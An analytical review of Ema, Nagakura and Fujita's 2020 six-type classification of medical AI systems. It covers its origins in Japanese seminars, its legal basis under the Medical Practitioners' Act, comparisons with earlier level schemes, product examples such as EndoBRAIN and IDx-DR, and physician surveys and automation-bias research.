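# Ema, Nagakura and Fujita's Type Classification for Medical AI (AIES 2020)

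## Where the classification came from

In February 2020, Arisa Ema, Katsue Nagakura and Takanori Fujita presented a seven-page paper at the annual AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society in New York. The paper sorts medical AI systems into six types, called Medical AI Types (MA Types) and lettered A to F. Medical AI here means software, often built with machine learning, that does part of a physician's work with a patient, such as recording symptoms, marking a suspicious spot on a scan or proposing a diagnosis. The types differ in who uses the software, whether the physician or the machine analyses the patient's data first, and whether a physician takes part at all.

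Ema researched technology governance at the University of Tokyo's Institute for Future Initiatives and had a second post at the research institute RIKEN. Nagakura was an editor at M3, which runs the physician web portal m3.com, and also had a post at the University of Tokyo institute. Fujita worked on health policy at Keio University's medical school and led a project on healthcare data at the World Economic Forum's centre in Japan.

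Within days of the conference, the three restated their paper twice as policy advice. On 10 February they released a short English version with three recommendations, *Proposal for Type Classification for Building Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Ema, Nagakura and Fujita, 2020). On 18 February they followed it with a longer Japanese version, *医療 AI ソフトウェアシステムの開発と実装を推進するためのタイプ分類の提案* (江間, 長倉 and 藤田, 2020), which sets out the types in tables and lists real products for some of them. Both versions rework the policy part of the conference paper, but the details differ. In both, the authors recommend using the types to reach a shared view of what a system is for. In the Japanese version they support this with the example of software that catches missed findings on scans, which can be useful without being very accurate. In the English version they instead discuss the size of the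 risk and which types each medical society should aim for.

Ema and colleagues started from the problem of overwork in health care. The Japanese version describes overburdened physicians and other health workers, a government that hopes AI will reduce their workload, and a health ministry promoting AI development in six priority areas. Very little of this AI was reaching clinical practice smoothly, which they attributed to a lack of common terms among the people who had to agree on a system. Developers judge a model by its accuracy on test data, but a physician also wants to know whether she will still have to read every scan herself, and an official wants to know who is responsible for a mistake.

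### The seminars

To identify the obstacles, Ema, Nagakura and Fujita held five two-hour weekend seminars between 19 January and 24 February 2019, on general practice, endoscopy, internal medicine, genomic medicine and ophthalmology. Most of the speakers were practising physicians or people building medical software, and some were both. One speaker at the ophthalmology seminar, for example, was a physician who also led the AI engineers in his hospital's eye department.

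A four-hour symposium on clinical implementation and trust followed on 15 June. Its six speakers included the heads of two AI companies, a board member of the Japan Medical Association and an official from the health ministry. The board member said the association had studied AI for two years, up to 2018, covering topics from the basics of deep learning to ethics, law and the position of patients (Institute for Future Initiatives, 2019).

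One of the company heads, Seigo Hara of the start-up MICIN, told a story that bears directly on the paper's concern with trust. His company is named after MYCIN, a program that Stanford researchers developed in the 1970s to recommend antibiotics. According to his account in the Institute for Future Initiatives' *データ活用に向けて診療報酬見直しを* (2019), MYCIN was highly accurate but never went into practical use, partly because physicians objected to a machine deciding on diagnosis and treatment. If he is right, better accuracy alone would not have been enough to get MYCIN adopted.

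Ema and Fujita joined the six speakers for a panel discussion. Hara complained that too little of medicine is recorded as data, and that the existing data were produced for other purposes, since hospitals keep electronic records for documentation and write insurance claims to get paid. A psychiatrist developing AI at Keio added that he was badly short of linked data, as the Institute for Future Initiatives (2019) reported. On training, Fujita objected to treating AI as a person and framing the subject as "doctor versus AI". He wanted physicians to learn to use it as a tool. The ministry official wanted people who understood its limits, so that nobody would assume an answer was certainly right because an AI had produced it, according to a second report by the Institute for Future Initiatives (2019).

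Alongside the seminars, the authors ran a small study in which they drew a workflow diagram of how physicians treat patients and asked the medical experts who attended to identify likely bottlenecks for AI. *Trust in Medical AI* (Ema, Nagakura and Fujita, 2019) lists the bottlenecks they reported: usefulness, accuracy, safety, convenience, security, cost, and situations that put the physician in a dilemma. Accuracy is only one of these, which helps explain why the later classification covers so much else. The authors treated the answers as qualitative material and planned a questionnaire for a much larger group, which became a survey of about 2,000 physicians.

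People who give up a weekend afternoon to discuss medical AI don't represent Japanese medicine as a whole, and they probably think better of the technology than their colleagues do. The lack of patient representatives is a more serious gap. Ema, Nagakura and Fujita count users among the people they consulted, but nobody on the speaker lists for the six events is listed as representing patients. The classification's account of patients' interests comes largely from professionals.

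### Who paid and who hosted

The Institute for Future Initiatives lists three grants that supported the work, from the Japan Society for the Promotion of Science, a Japan Science and Technology Agency programme and the Toyota Foundation. Fujita headed the first project, on bringing medical AI into use, and Ema headed the other two. Ema's institute (under an earlier name until April 2019), Keio's medical AI centre and the editorial team of m3.com hosted the seminars, with cooperation from RIKEN, the Japan Deep Learning Association and the World Economic Forum's centre.

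M3 is the only host with something to sell. In a press release about the paper, M3 (2020) described a portal with more than 280,000 physician members in Japan, a business in marketing and clinical trials, and a recent expansion into developing AI diagnostic tools. It stood to gain from physicians adopting AI, and it co-hosted the seminars and employed one of the three authors. The acknowledgements in the Japanese version list twelve people who gave advice, five of them from companies, including the heads of three start-ups. The six types show no obvious bias towards any product, but this commercial involvement is consistent with the project's focus on how to get AI into clinics, which left less attention for whether a given system belonged there at all.

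### Four steps and three substeps

The classification rests on a picture of what happens between a patient's arrival and the outcome. 江間 and colleagues took it from an earlier ministry-funded study of computer support in care, led by Kazuaki Yokoyama, who also advised them. It describes care as Japanese hospitals and clinics provide it under public health insurance, and has four steps:

1. interview and examination
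2. testing
3. diagnosis
4. treatment

The steps are separated by substeps in which the physician plans what to do next. The physician chooses tests after the interview, forms a diagnostic hypothesis after the tests, and chooses a treatment after the diagnosis.

A patient has sudden bad headaches. The physician asks about them and examines her (a step), decides that a brain scan is worthwhile (a substep) and has it done (a step). The images suggest a bulging artery (a substep), and the physician settles on that diagnosis (a step). The next tasks are weighing surgery against watchful waiting (a substep) and carrying out the choice (a step). Software could help at any of these points, but a program that marks the artery for the physician to consider is very different from one that issues the diagnosis itself. Ema, Nagakura and Fujita describe the first as supporting care within a substep and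 the second as automating a step.

Ema, Nagakura and Fujita excluded work that surrounds care but isn't part of a physician's diagnosis, such as putting documents in order. They also excluded surgical robots that carry out treatment. Prevention, follow-up after a hospital stay and treatment given as a test (to see whether the patient responds) fall outside the four steps too, though the authors thought their types could apply there.

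The classification leaves out most paperwork, which is a little odd for a project that began with physicians' overwork. Much of what wears physicians down is clerical, and software can help with clerical tasks without touching a medical judgement. British commentators were arguing in 2018 that AI should start with dull routine work. Ema, Nagakura and Fujita did include the gathering and entering of patient information, because it feeds into care, and they called for later discussion of the rest.

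### The 2018 notice and Article 17

Japanese law shaped the scheme as much as clinical practice did. Article 17 of the Medical Practitioners' Act allows only physicians to practise medicine. In December 2018 the health ministry issued a notice on how this applies to programs that use AI to support diagnosis and treatment. In *Questionnaire Survey Investigating Trust in Medical AI*, Ema, Nagakura and Fujita (2020) summarise the notice in English as meaning that AI is "only a support tool" and that the physician is responsible for the decision.

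At the June symposium, a ministry official recalled that the ministry had set up an advisory panel on AI in health care in January 2017, according to the Institute for Future Initiatives' (2019) summary of the talk. That panel had already concluded that because an AI's estimates can be wrong, the physician should make the final decision and be responsible for it. The ministry tied that view to a specific article of law in the notice.

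The scope of Article 17 is less clear than its wording suggests, because the Act doesn't define medical practice precisely. The fullest discussion from the time is 井上 (2019), in *医療におけるＡＩ関連技術の利活用に伴う倫理的・法的・社会的課題の研究*, the report of a ministry-funded group led by Yusuke Inoue of the University of Tokyo. Akiko Funabashi's chapter on the notice gives the working test. An act is reserved to physicians if it could endanger the body unless someone performs it with a physician's knowledge and skill. She thinks the vagueness is useful because it leaves room for new technology. Once a machine does a task more safely than a person, as a CT scanner does, the machine can take over that task. In her view, AI could take over parts of diagnosis in the same way, but the physician would still be responsible for the final judgement.

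Article 20 also forbids physicians to treat patients they have not examined themselves, with penalties for violations, so an AI's result alone can't complete an examination. 井上 also asked how much a physician must check the machine's output if the physician is responsible for the final decision, which the notice does not specify.

In the Japanese version, Ema, Nagakura and Fujita interpret the notice as limiting AI to support within substeps, and conclude that automating a whole step was not permitted in Japan at the time. "Substep" is their interpretation of the ministry's word "support". The interpretation is reasonable, but it makes the legal limit look clearer than Funabashi's test does.

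### Two earlier schemes

Others had already tried to put medical AI in order. The Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices Agency (PMDA), which reviews drugs and devices in Japan, had a committee of experts look at the question. PMDA's *ＡＩを活用した医療診断システム・医療機器等に関する課題と提言 2017* (2017) contains a ladder of five levels for software that supports diagnosis from images, modelled on the levels for self-driving cars:

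1. The software measures something, such as the position or largest diameter of a tumour, and shows it to the physician.
2. It offers a diagnostic result, for instance normal or abnormal, or how far a disease has advanced.
3. It combines images with other clinical information into an overall diagnosis for the physician to use.
4. It diagnoses automatically, but a physician must approve every result.
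5. It diagnoses with no physician in between.

The committee asked for reasonable accuracy at level 2, accuracy at least equal to a physician's at level 3, and accuracy better than a physician's at levels 4 and 5. It didn't apply the levels to treatment, where a machine such as a surgical robot can act directly on the patient's body. For treatment, it referred to an international technical report on degrees of autonomy.

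The other scheme came from the American cardiologist Eric Topol, who compared levels of medical AI with those of self-driving cars in a January 2019 review in *Nature Medicine*. Ema and colleagues cite both schemes and object that a framework based only on the developer's perspective doesn't necessarily suit health workers, users or policymakers.

This objection is somewhat unfair to the PMDA report as a whole. The committee gave a whole chapter to ethics and responsibility, including a diagram of how the relationship between AI, physician and patient changes as AI takes a larger role. It also wanted physicians to learn the difference between software that gives a second reading and software that works alongside them as they read. But the objection does apply to the five levels, which are based on what the software produces and whether a physician signs off. They don't account for whether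 the physician forms a view before seeing the software's output, whether that physician knows the field, or whether the patient is in a hospital or a pharmacy. Ema, Nagakura and Fujita built their classification around those differences.

Ema, Nagakura and Fujita also dropped the word "level". Health workers had told them that, for the time being, a classification shouldn't point towards full automation, as a self-driving scale does. They chose "type" instead, and in the Japanese version they insist that each type stands on its own and that A to F is not a progression. The lettering undermines this claim, because the physician's role does shrink, roughly, from A to F. When M3 announced the paper a month later, it explained the types by how much intervention each one needs from health staff.

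## The six types and what separates them

The fullest account of the six types is in the Japanese version of the proposal, where 江間 and colleagues describe each type in three columns. The first column covers, from a developer's point of view, how accurate the software must be and what its user interface must let people see and do. The second covers the effects on medical staff, including how they would use the system and whether regulations would have to change. The third covers the effects on patients and on users who may not have seen a physician.

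Type Classification for Medical AI also divides each stage of care into input, analysis and output. Somebody enters information about the patient, a physician or a program interprets it, and one or the other presents the result, such as a diagnosis. The types differ mainly in whether the physician or the program does the analysis first and which of them presents the result.

### Types A, B and C

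Type A, information input support, covers software that helps collect or record patient information while the physician does all the medical thinking. The paper's examples include speech recognition for dictating into electronic records and software that removes noise from MRI scans. The physician spends less time on data entry, but somebody has to manage and interpret the accumulated data. Patients may wait less, but those who type in their symptoms instead of describing them to a physician need some computer skills. The MRI example fits slightly awkwardly because cleaning up a scan changes what the physician sees and could in principle remove a small lesion along with the noise.

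Type B is secondary care support, in which the physician judges first and then gets a second opinion from the software. The interface has to let her judge independently, for instance by holding back the software's result until she has recorded her own. The software only has to be accurate enough to be useful. One example in the paper is EIRL aneurysm, a program that looks for bulging arteries on brain MRI scans. Another, from Keio University and Fujitsu, uses a radiologist's written report to estimate how urgently the patient needs treatment.

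Type B gives the physician some protection against missed findings but doesn't directly save her any work. A hospital might use it in place of a second physician's check. For patients, quality should vary less between hospitals. The authors also say the software may influence the physician's judgement.

Type C is primary care support, where "primary" means that the software analyses the data first and doesn't refer to family doctors. An experienced physician, one with mature knowledge of the field, then acts on the analysis. Because the physician has less to interpret, this type could relieve overworked physicians far more than Type B, but the authors require the software to be as accurate as an experienced physician.

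Their main example of Type C is EndoBRAIN, a program for examining the colon with an endoscope (a camera on a flexible tube). According to オリンパス's *AI を搭載した内視鏡画像診断支援ソフトウェア「EndoBRAIN®」を発売* (2019), an announcement by the program's distributor, Olympus, it analyses images from an endoscope that magnifies up to 520 times. During the examination, it gives a numerical likelihood that a polyp is neoplastic, meaning an early cancer or a precursor that the physician should remove.

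### Types D, E and F

Type D, advanced care support, works like Type C except that the physician lacks deep knowledge of the field. The software guides her through the interview, tests and diagnosis. A clinic in a region with no eye specialist could then give its patients eye care that it couldn't offer before. Ema and colleagues warn that software may influence the physician's judgement under Types B and C. Oddly, they give no such warning for Type D, where the physician is least able to question the result.

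In Type E, no physician is involved. The software makes the diagnosis or writes the prescription and presents it to the user and to non-physician health staff. The user goes to a particular place, such as a pharmacy or an optician's shop, and follows the software's instructions there. Type F involves no staff either, and the user can do everything on a phone or computer anywhere. The authors note that both types would need new rules. They also say that patients would have more choice of where to get care and, with Type F, when.

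The following table combines these descriptions with the authors' examples.

| Type | Input | Analysis | Output | Accuracy required | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Patient or staff, with help from software | Physician | Physician | None stated | Dictation into records |
| B | Patient or staff | Physician first, then software | Physician | Enough to support care | EIRL aneurysm |
| C | Patient or staff | Software first, then experienced physician | Physician | Equal to an experienced physician | EndoBRAIN |
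| D | Patient or staff | Software | Physician without experience in the field | Equal to an experienced physician | IDx-DR (a likeness only) |
| E | User, at a fixed place | Software | Software, to user and non-physician staff | Equal to an experienced physician | None |
| F | User, anywhere | Software | Software, to user | Equal to an experienced physician | None |

Apart from the need for computer skills under Type A, the patients' column contains only benefits. It does not include the harm to a patient who gets a wrong prescription from a machine with no physician present.

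Surprisingly, the accuracy requirement stays the same from Type C to Type F, even though an experienced physician can catch the software's mistakes in Type C and nobody can in Type F. The PMDA's committee had asked for software to be more accurate than physicians once it diagnoses automatically.

The requirement for Type D may be too strict. Fujita's 2021 report on the research grant describes MYCIN, the antibiotics program, as better than physicians who didn't specialise in bacterial infections and worse than those who did. A program like that would fail the requirement, but it could still improve care in a town without a specialist, because it would be better than the physician who is there.

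### The endoscopy example

Ema and colleagues compare two uses of equally accurate endoscopy software to show that accuracy alone doesn't determine the type. The software is Type B if physicians use it as a double check, and Type C if it shows them where a cancer is during the examination.

Suppose the software finds 95 of every 100 lesions. If it checks the images after the physician has examined the colon and recorded her findings, the five it misses matter only if she missed them too, and then the patient is no worse off than without the software. If it instead marks lesions on the live image, the physician may find lesions faster, but she may also look less carefully at unmarked tissue, and then the five misses can do harm. A developer who tested only the model would get the same score in both cases.

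A product for the second use reached the market soon after the proposal. Olympus announced EndoBRAIN-EYE, a program that detects polyps and other lesions in real time during the examination, in *AI を搭載した内視鏡画像診断支援ソフトウェア「EndoBRAIN-EYE」を発売* (2020). In testing, it detected 95% of real lesions (its sensitivity) and correctly left alone 89% of normal cases (its specificity).

It is less clear that the software goes first in this case, because the endoscopist is watching the same live picture and may notice a polyp before or after the mark appears. Types B and C are defined by the order of the two analyses, which here happen at once. The paper's example puts this use under Type C, which is sensible if the question is whether she can form a view without the software, but fits less well if the question is who looked first.

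The manufacturer's instructions for related products make Type C harder to apply. The label in PMDA's *内視鏡画像診断支援ソフトウェア EndoBRAIN-X* (2026) warns that the program can be wrong. Physicians are to carry out their usual observation, treat the result only as a reference, and take responsibility for the diagnosis and treatment. A physician who follows those instructions is using the program much as Ema, Nagakura and Fujita describe Type B. PMDA's *内視鏡画像診断支援ソフトウェア EndoBRAIN-Plus* (2026) describes a third product, which shows no result unless the endoscopist presses a button to capture an image. She must therefore find the lesion and decide that it deserves a closer look before the software contributes anything, although the software may still be the first to classify it.

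Type Classification for Medical AI lists under Type B a system that analyses a patient's genetic mutations, matches them against databases and writes a report on suitable drugs, which a panel of experts then interprets. This example fits the definition of Type C instead, because the machine analyses first and the physicians second.

These cases suggest that Types B and C describe ways of working more than products. That fits the paper's main recommendation, which is to start from purpose and use and design the interface accordingly. But it also means that a hospital can't tell which type it has from the product alone and would have to observe how its physicians work.

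### "Type" and "level"

Health workers' objections to full automation are one reason to prefer "type" to "level". Another, practical reason is that a scale of levels makes a level 2 product look like an unfinished version of level 5. In the endoscopy example that would be misleading, because a hospital that wants a double check has a good reason to stay with Type B, even if its software is accurate enough for Type C.

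However, Ema and colleagues also predict that Type B will be used only during a transitional period. Their only explanation is that technology, institutions and users' needs will change. Their reasoning is probably that Type B adds a reading without saving the physician time, so once software matches an experienced physician, there is less reason to have her read first. That reasoning leads from Type B to Type C, which looks a lot like a step up a scale.

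It also undervalues Type B. When the physician and the software read independently, they catch errors that they would miss if one reading influenced the other. This holds however good the software becomes, as long as the two make different mistakes. Fujita's report describes high demand for Type B in the authors' 2019 survey, but he expected physicians' views to change as the performance and role of medical AI changed, so the survey doesn't settle whether the prediction is right.

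Ema, Nagakura and Fujita also discuss the future of patient-centred medicine, in which care is organised more around the patient than the hospital. They write that it will need Types D, E and F as well as Types A, B and C, which lighten the load on medical staff. (Their table, however, lists Type B as not directly lightening the physician's load.) They also want developers of Type A systems to store data in a structured form, because those systems supply the data for Types B to F, which are hard to build from poorly structured records. They expect Type B to fade away and Types D to F to arrive once the law allows them.

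This is compatible with the claim that the types have no direction, because a forecast about which types will become common is different from a ranking of which is best. Ema and colleagues say that people should keep discussing which type suits the technology, the institutions and the users' needs. In the English version, they leave it to each clinical department and academic society to discuss which types to aim for, so eye specialists and surgeons could reach different answers. But a physician who feared full automation would still find much to worry about in the Japanese version. The change of word removed the idea that every product should move towards Type F, but the authors still expected that medicine as a whole would come to include it.

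### Is Type D support or automation?

Type D is the hardest to place. In their table, Ema and colleagues group Types A to C as support for care and Types D to F as automation of care, and they conclude that Japan did not permit the second group. But in the text they name only Types E and F as automation and describe Type D separately, as still needing a physician.

The legal conclusion is hard to defend for Type D, because a physician makes the final decision, as the 2018 notice requires. A family doctor who uses software to judge a skin lesion is still a licensed physician, and neither the notice nor Article 17 obviously forbids this use of software.

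The authors' grouping can still be defended. A physician who doesn't know the field can do little to check the analysis, so her decision may amount to passing on the software's. M3's press release groups the types in a way that shows this. Types A to C need a health professional for the input, the analysis or both, Types D and E need one only for the output, and Type F needs none. This puts the physician in Type D in the same position as the pharmacist in Type E. M3's grouping is arguably the better description of who does the work, but it is a worse guide to the law, because the physician has a licence to practise medicine and the pharmacist doesn't.

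*AI 診断支援を国家戦略の柱へ* (2026), from the Health and Global Policy Institute, a think tank in Tokyo, treats this kind of use as support. The institute lists two roles for AI in diagnosis. AI can speed up everyday work, and it can supply expertise from fields that a provider doesn't know, for example by picking up a possible rare disease in primary care so that the patient gets to the right specialist. In both roles, the institute writes, AI only assists and the provider makes the final decision. This position doesn't settle the law, but it shows that Ema, Nagakura and Fujita's line between support and automation was not the only reasonable one.

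The line between Types C and D is also hard to draw in practice, because it depends on how much the physician knows. Ema, Nagakura and Fujita put EndoBRAIN under Type C, for experienced physicians. But in the main comparison on the label that PMDA publishes, the manufacturer tested it against 20 non-specialists, using 100 lesions of 10 millimetres or less. Nagoya University (名古屋大学, 2022), which had helped develop the program, later reported an international study that included only non-specialist endoscopists with ordinary diagnostic ability.

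The physicians examined 1,289 patients and found 892 lesions, of which 359 were neoplastic. With EndoBRAIN, the share of harmless lesions they correctly identified rose from 83.1% to 85.9%, and the share of lesions they could diagnose with high confidence rose from 74.2% to 92.6%. Sensitivity, the study's main measure, did not change significantly.

This was Type C or Type D depending on whether an endoscopist of ordinary ability has "mature knowledge" of the field, and Type Classification for Medical AI gives no test for that. If she doesn't, a program already on sale in Japan becomes a forbidden type when a less experienced colleague uses it. Ema, Nagakura and Fujita probably didn't intend this.

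### IDx-DR and the Apple Watch

Ema and colleagues cite IDx-DR as a foreign system resembling Type D. This American program screens people with diabetes for retinopathy, a disease of the retina that can cause blindness. According to Retinal Physician's *FDA approves first AI device to detect diabetic retinopathy*, a doctor uploads pictures of the patient's retinas. If the pictures are good enough, the software recommends either referring the patient to an eye specialist or screening again in 12 months.

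The doctor using IDx-DR may know little about eyes, which fits Type D, but no clinician has to interpret the pictures or the result. The manufacturer, Digital Diagnostics, now calls the product LumineticsCore, describes it as autonomous and offers it for routine primary care visits. In Type D, the physician practises medicine with the software's help, whereas IDx-DR completes the screening itself and the physician then advises the patient and arranges a referral. This example supports grouping Type D with automation better than anything in the paper's definition of the type. If a pharmacist took over after the screening instead of a physician, the same software would be Type E.

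The Apple Watch is harder to classify. The authors' Type C, where an experienced physician acts on the software's analysis, includes an app that detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, from the watch's sensor data. This makes sense from a cardiologist's perspective, because the patient arrives with a warning from the software's first analysis and the cardiologist decides which tests to order. The authors presumably had this in mind, since they list the app under the planning of tests.

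For the wearer, the app looks more like Type F. The software analyses her pulse at home and gives her the result with no health worker present. INNERVISION (2026), a Japanese medical imaging magazine, describes home electrocardiogram and heart-rate programs as widely used products that patients can buy without a physician's guidance. But Type F requires a diagnosis or a prescription, and a warning isn't quite a diagnosis, so the app doesn't fully fit there either. The choice matters because Ema, Nagakura and Fujita considered Type C lawful in Japan and Type F unlawful. They have no type for software that alerts a person at home and leaves the diagnosis to a physician she may not see.

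## What the types imply for trust and responsibility

Ema, Nagakura and Fujita put "building trust" in the title of their conference paper but barely mention trust in the two policy versions. In the English version, the word appears only in the title. In the Japanese version, Ema and colleagues mention it only in recommending health system reform, where they ask reformers to keep in mind trust and responsibility as they affect physicians and AI systems. They don't explain in either version how sorting software into six types would lead anyone to trust it, so readers have to piece that argument together from the type tables, the physician survey and Fujita's reports on the research grant.

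### From six types to a question about trust

The argument starts from the very different things that "medical AI" covers. According to the Institute for Future Initiatives, Ema said at the June 2019 symposium that society lumps them together, and that policymakers, users and journalists needed to understand the differences. Fujita gives much the same reason for creating the types in the final report on the grant, *Research towards implementation of medical AI based on Big Data* (2021). In his interim report, he remarks that even an automated external defibrillator (AED) counts as medical AI by definition.

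An AED reads the heart rhythm of someone who has collapsed and tells a bystander whether to give a shock. Most people would use one without wondering whether they trust AI, but some of them would refuse a prescription from an app. Asking them whether they trust medical AI in general would reveal little about what they would do in either case.

Who has to trust the software, and with what, depends on the type. In the interim report, Fujita lists what he thinks matters for adoption: the boundary between the physician's responsibility and the AI's, specialists' trust (including their view of the AI's accuracy), patients' trust, and the risks and benefits. He doesn't match these to the types, so the following table does, based on Ema, Nagakura and Fujita's definitions and the rule in the 2018 notice that the physician makes the final decision.

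| Type | Who relies on the software | What they rely on it for | Who answers for an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Physician | A faithful record or image | Physician |
| B | Physician, after her own reading | Catching what she missed | Physician |
| C | Experienced physician | A first analysis that she can check | Physician |
| D | Physician from another field | An analysis that she can barely check | Physician |
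| E | Patient and non-physician staff | The diagnosis or prescription | No settled answer |
| F | Patient | The diagnosis or prescription | No settled answer |

The physician's ability to check the software shrinks from Type B to Type D, but her responsibility stays the same. If she misses a bulging artery on a brain scan, she is responsible whether she read the scan herself first or followed the software's guidance in a field she doesn't know. That is reasonable under Type B but rather harsh under Type D. This mismatch is probably the best reason to discuss responsibility by type, although Ema, Nagakura and Fujita don't raise it in either policy version.

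The problem gets worse when the physician and the software disagree. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma identify three answers in the academic debate: the physician may defer to the software, overrule it or ask another person. A radiologist using Type B software can overrule it based on her own reading of the scan, or she can show the scan to a colleague. A physician using Type D software has little basis for overruling it and perhaps no specialist to ask, so in practice she can only defer.

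Hatori, the Japan Medical Association board member at the symposium, anticipated this. He insisted that the physician makes the final decision, but pointed out that when an aeroplane faces an accident, the computer rather than the pilot may choose how to avoid it. He thought medicine could end up in the same position, according to the Institute for Future Initiatives' report of his talk, *内視鏡AI「手の届く値段で実現したら二次読影で使いたい」、日医がAI研究開発をサポート*.

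If all this is right, people should settle questions of trust and responsibility separately for each type, but the type alone isn't enough to settle them. Type A includes both dictation and MRI clean-up, and erasing a lesion from a scan is much worse than transcribing a word incorrectly. In the English version, Ema and colleagues partly allow for this by asking specialties to weigh the size of the risk as well.

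### The three recommendations

Ema, Nagakura and Fujita first recommend that everyone involved agree on a system's purpose and use, identify its type from these, and only then settle the design. The main benefit is that they discover misunderstandings early. If radiologists expect software that double-checks their readings and the company is building software that reads first, they will find out before anyone installs it. Of the three recommendations, this one is the most clearly connected to trust, because the physician learns what she will have to rely on.

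The second recommendation is to make the data from everyday care reusable, beginning with Type A systems, which collect it. On the symposium panel, Tanaka, a physician at a Kyoto hospital, said that endoscopists had to enter details such as smoking, drinking and family history twice, once for AI and once for the patient's record. Patients also had to answer the same questions at check-ups and again at the hospital. He suggested making a few standard questions a condition of insurance payment, so that physicians would have a reason to ask them.

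Endoscopy was one of the easier fields. Tada, who headed an endoscopy AI company, said that the field's specialist society had already standardised the terms in reports. Ema replied to the panel that specialties differed so much that they would first have to work out what "standard data" meant in each. Good records would help developers build more accurate software and help hospitals check it, but this recommendation is mostly about the supply of data and has little to do with trust.

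The third recommendation is reform towards patient-centred care, including a right to data portability, which would let patients hold their medical data in digital form and take it elsewhere. Ema and colleagues point to European moves to give patients control of their information, and to Japan's ageing population, which makes prevention and chronic illness more important. According to the Institute for Future Initiatives' second panel report, Tanaka had argued at the symposium that patients should keep their own medical histories so that an emergency physician could treat them with more confidence. He added, probably exaggerating, that Japan was the only country where hospitals handled this information without the patient managing it.

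Portability would matter most for Types E and F, where the patient supplies the information and receives the result. It would give her some control over the information but wouldn't determine who is responsible for a wrong diagnosis, a question that Type Classification for Medical AI leaves to the reformers.

### What 2,000 physicians wanted

Ema, Nagakura and Fujita surveyed physicians online in May and June 2019. They aimed for 1,000 responses and got about twice that many. Fujita reports 2,004, while Ema and colleagues report 2,005. They started from Ema's earlier questionnaires on attitudes to technology and wrote scenarios based on the types.

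The team's accounts disagree about whether the types or the survey came first. In the English summary of the final report, Fujita writes that the team prepared the types from the results of the survey and other research. In the Japanese text he describes the types before the survey, and Ema and colleagues use the same order. The Japanese order is much more likely, since the survey's scenarios were based on the types. The physicians were responding to divisions that the team had already chosen, so their answers can show which types they liked but not whether six is the right number or whether the types are divided in the right places.

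Fujita reports high demand for Type B, the double check. Hatori, for example, performs endoscopies himself and admitted to some fear of the unknown, but said he would like to try endoscopy AI for second readings if it became affordable. A physician gives up very little by using Type B, though it doesn't save her much time either. Perhaps physicians worried more about missing something than about their hours, or did not yet believe that software could do the first reading.

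The physicians also cared more about whether the software was useful, safe and convenient than about whether its explanation convinced them. They considered it useful if it performed at least as well as existing methods. Fujita notes that physicians apply the same standards to devices without AI. This makes sense, since they use plenty of drugs whose workings nobody fully understands.

But this finding may not hold for every type. A physician with her own reading can compare it with the software's answer and do without an explanation, but one working outside her field has no reading to compare, so an explanation may be one of the few things she can check. If most respondents had Type B in mind, their answers are weak evidence of what physicians would need under Type D.

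The survey results also call for caution because Fujita reports them in words, without percentages, so "high" demand could mean a large lead or a small one. Most respondents can't have had much experience of such software. Japan's first diagnostic software for endoscopy images, EndoBRAIN, only went on sale in 2019, according to 日本医師会 (2026), the Japan Medical Association. Fujita also suspected that the pandemic had changed attitudes since the survey.

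### Other surveys in Japan

Tamori, Yamashina and colleagues, in *Acceptance of the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Medicine Among Japan's Doctors*, surveyed 399 doctors and 600 members of the public in 2018. They defined medical AI as AI that determines diagnosis and treatment without a doctor, which corresponds to Types E and F. About 65% of all respondents thought it would be necessary in future, but only 45% intended to use it. Nearly three quarters worried about who would be accountable. Doctors were somewhat more willing than the public to use it.

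Doctors in one survey appeared fairly open to replacing the physician, while those in the other appeared mainly to want a safety net. These results are compatible because the two groups were asked about different things under the same name. The results are good evidence for the first step of the paper's argument.

Patients have different priorities. In *医療における人工知能の受容性*, Iwata, Morita and colleagues (2020) asked 15,001 people what they valued in medical care. Reliable diagnosis came first and dialogue with the physician second, though people varied a lot in how much they valued it. They would also prefer a physician to tell them how long they had to live. Type F might one day offer reliable diagnosis, but it removes dialogue with the physician.

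Other research supports this. Yokoi, Eguchi and Fujita found that people trusted AI less than a doctor. In a survey by Inoue's ministry-funded group, members of the public ranked disregard for patients' values third among their concerns about medical AI. The same group approached 1,039 physicians, but only 300 answered, and surveys of busy physicians mostly reach those willing to take part. The patients' column of the type tables includes neither dialogue nor values.

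### Can a second opinion stay independent?

Type B depends on the physician making her own judgement. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite one's own judgement or contrary evidence, can undermine this. A radiologist may read a scan correctly but change her mind when she sees that the software disagrees, in which case the double check has introduced an error.

Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, measured how strong the effect can be. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of which were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 45%.

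These radiologists saw the suggestion before giving a rating, so the experiment is closer to Types C and D than to Type B. The result is alarming for Type D because the least experienced readers were the easiest to mislead. It also casts doubt on Type C, where the classification relies on an experienced physician to catch mistakes.

For Type B, the best reply is the paper's interface requirement, because a result that the software holds back can't influence the physician's first reading. Doraiswamy and Benioff describe a Duke University study that supports this order. The researchers tested software that looks for swelling and tiny bleeds in the brain scans of Alzheimer's patients. It helped expert radiologists find these subtle spots, but it also raised false alarms, often over harmless blurs. The team concluded that radiologists should read the scan carefully first and then use the software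 as a second opinion.

A recorded first reading also lets a hospital count how often its physicians change their minds and how often they were right to, though it can't stop them from changing a correct answer.

Dependence that develops gradually is harder to prevent. At the symposium, Hatori recalled that physicians once read electrocardiograms themselves and now get the machine's reading, and he wondered whether their skills would decline. Tanaka agreed that they might.

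Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, later found signs of this at four Polish centres. They compared examinations done without AI before and after the centres began using it for other examinations. The share in which endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a type of growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the decline. But if AI was the cause, holding back the software's result is not enough, because the physician's independent reading gets worse too. Tanaka's answer was to use AI to train physicians as well, which could help if they also keep practising without it.

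### Can anyone trust software at all?

Philosophers have a more basic objection to building trust in medical AI. Companies, policymakers and researchers have proposed trust as the right attitude towards systems that people can't fully understand, but Starke and Ienca note in *Misplaced Trust and Distrust* that the notion is still fiercely disputed in medical ethics.

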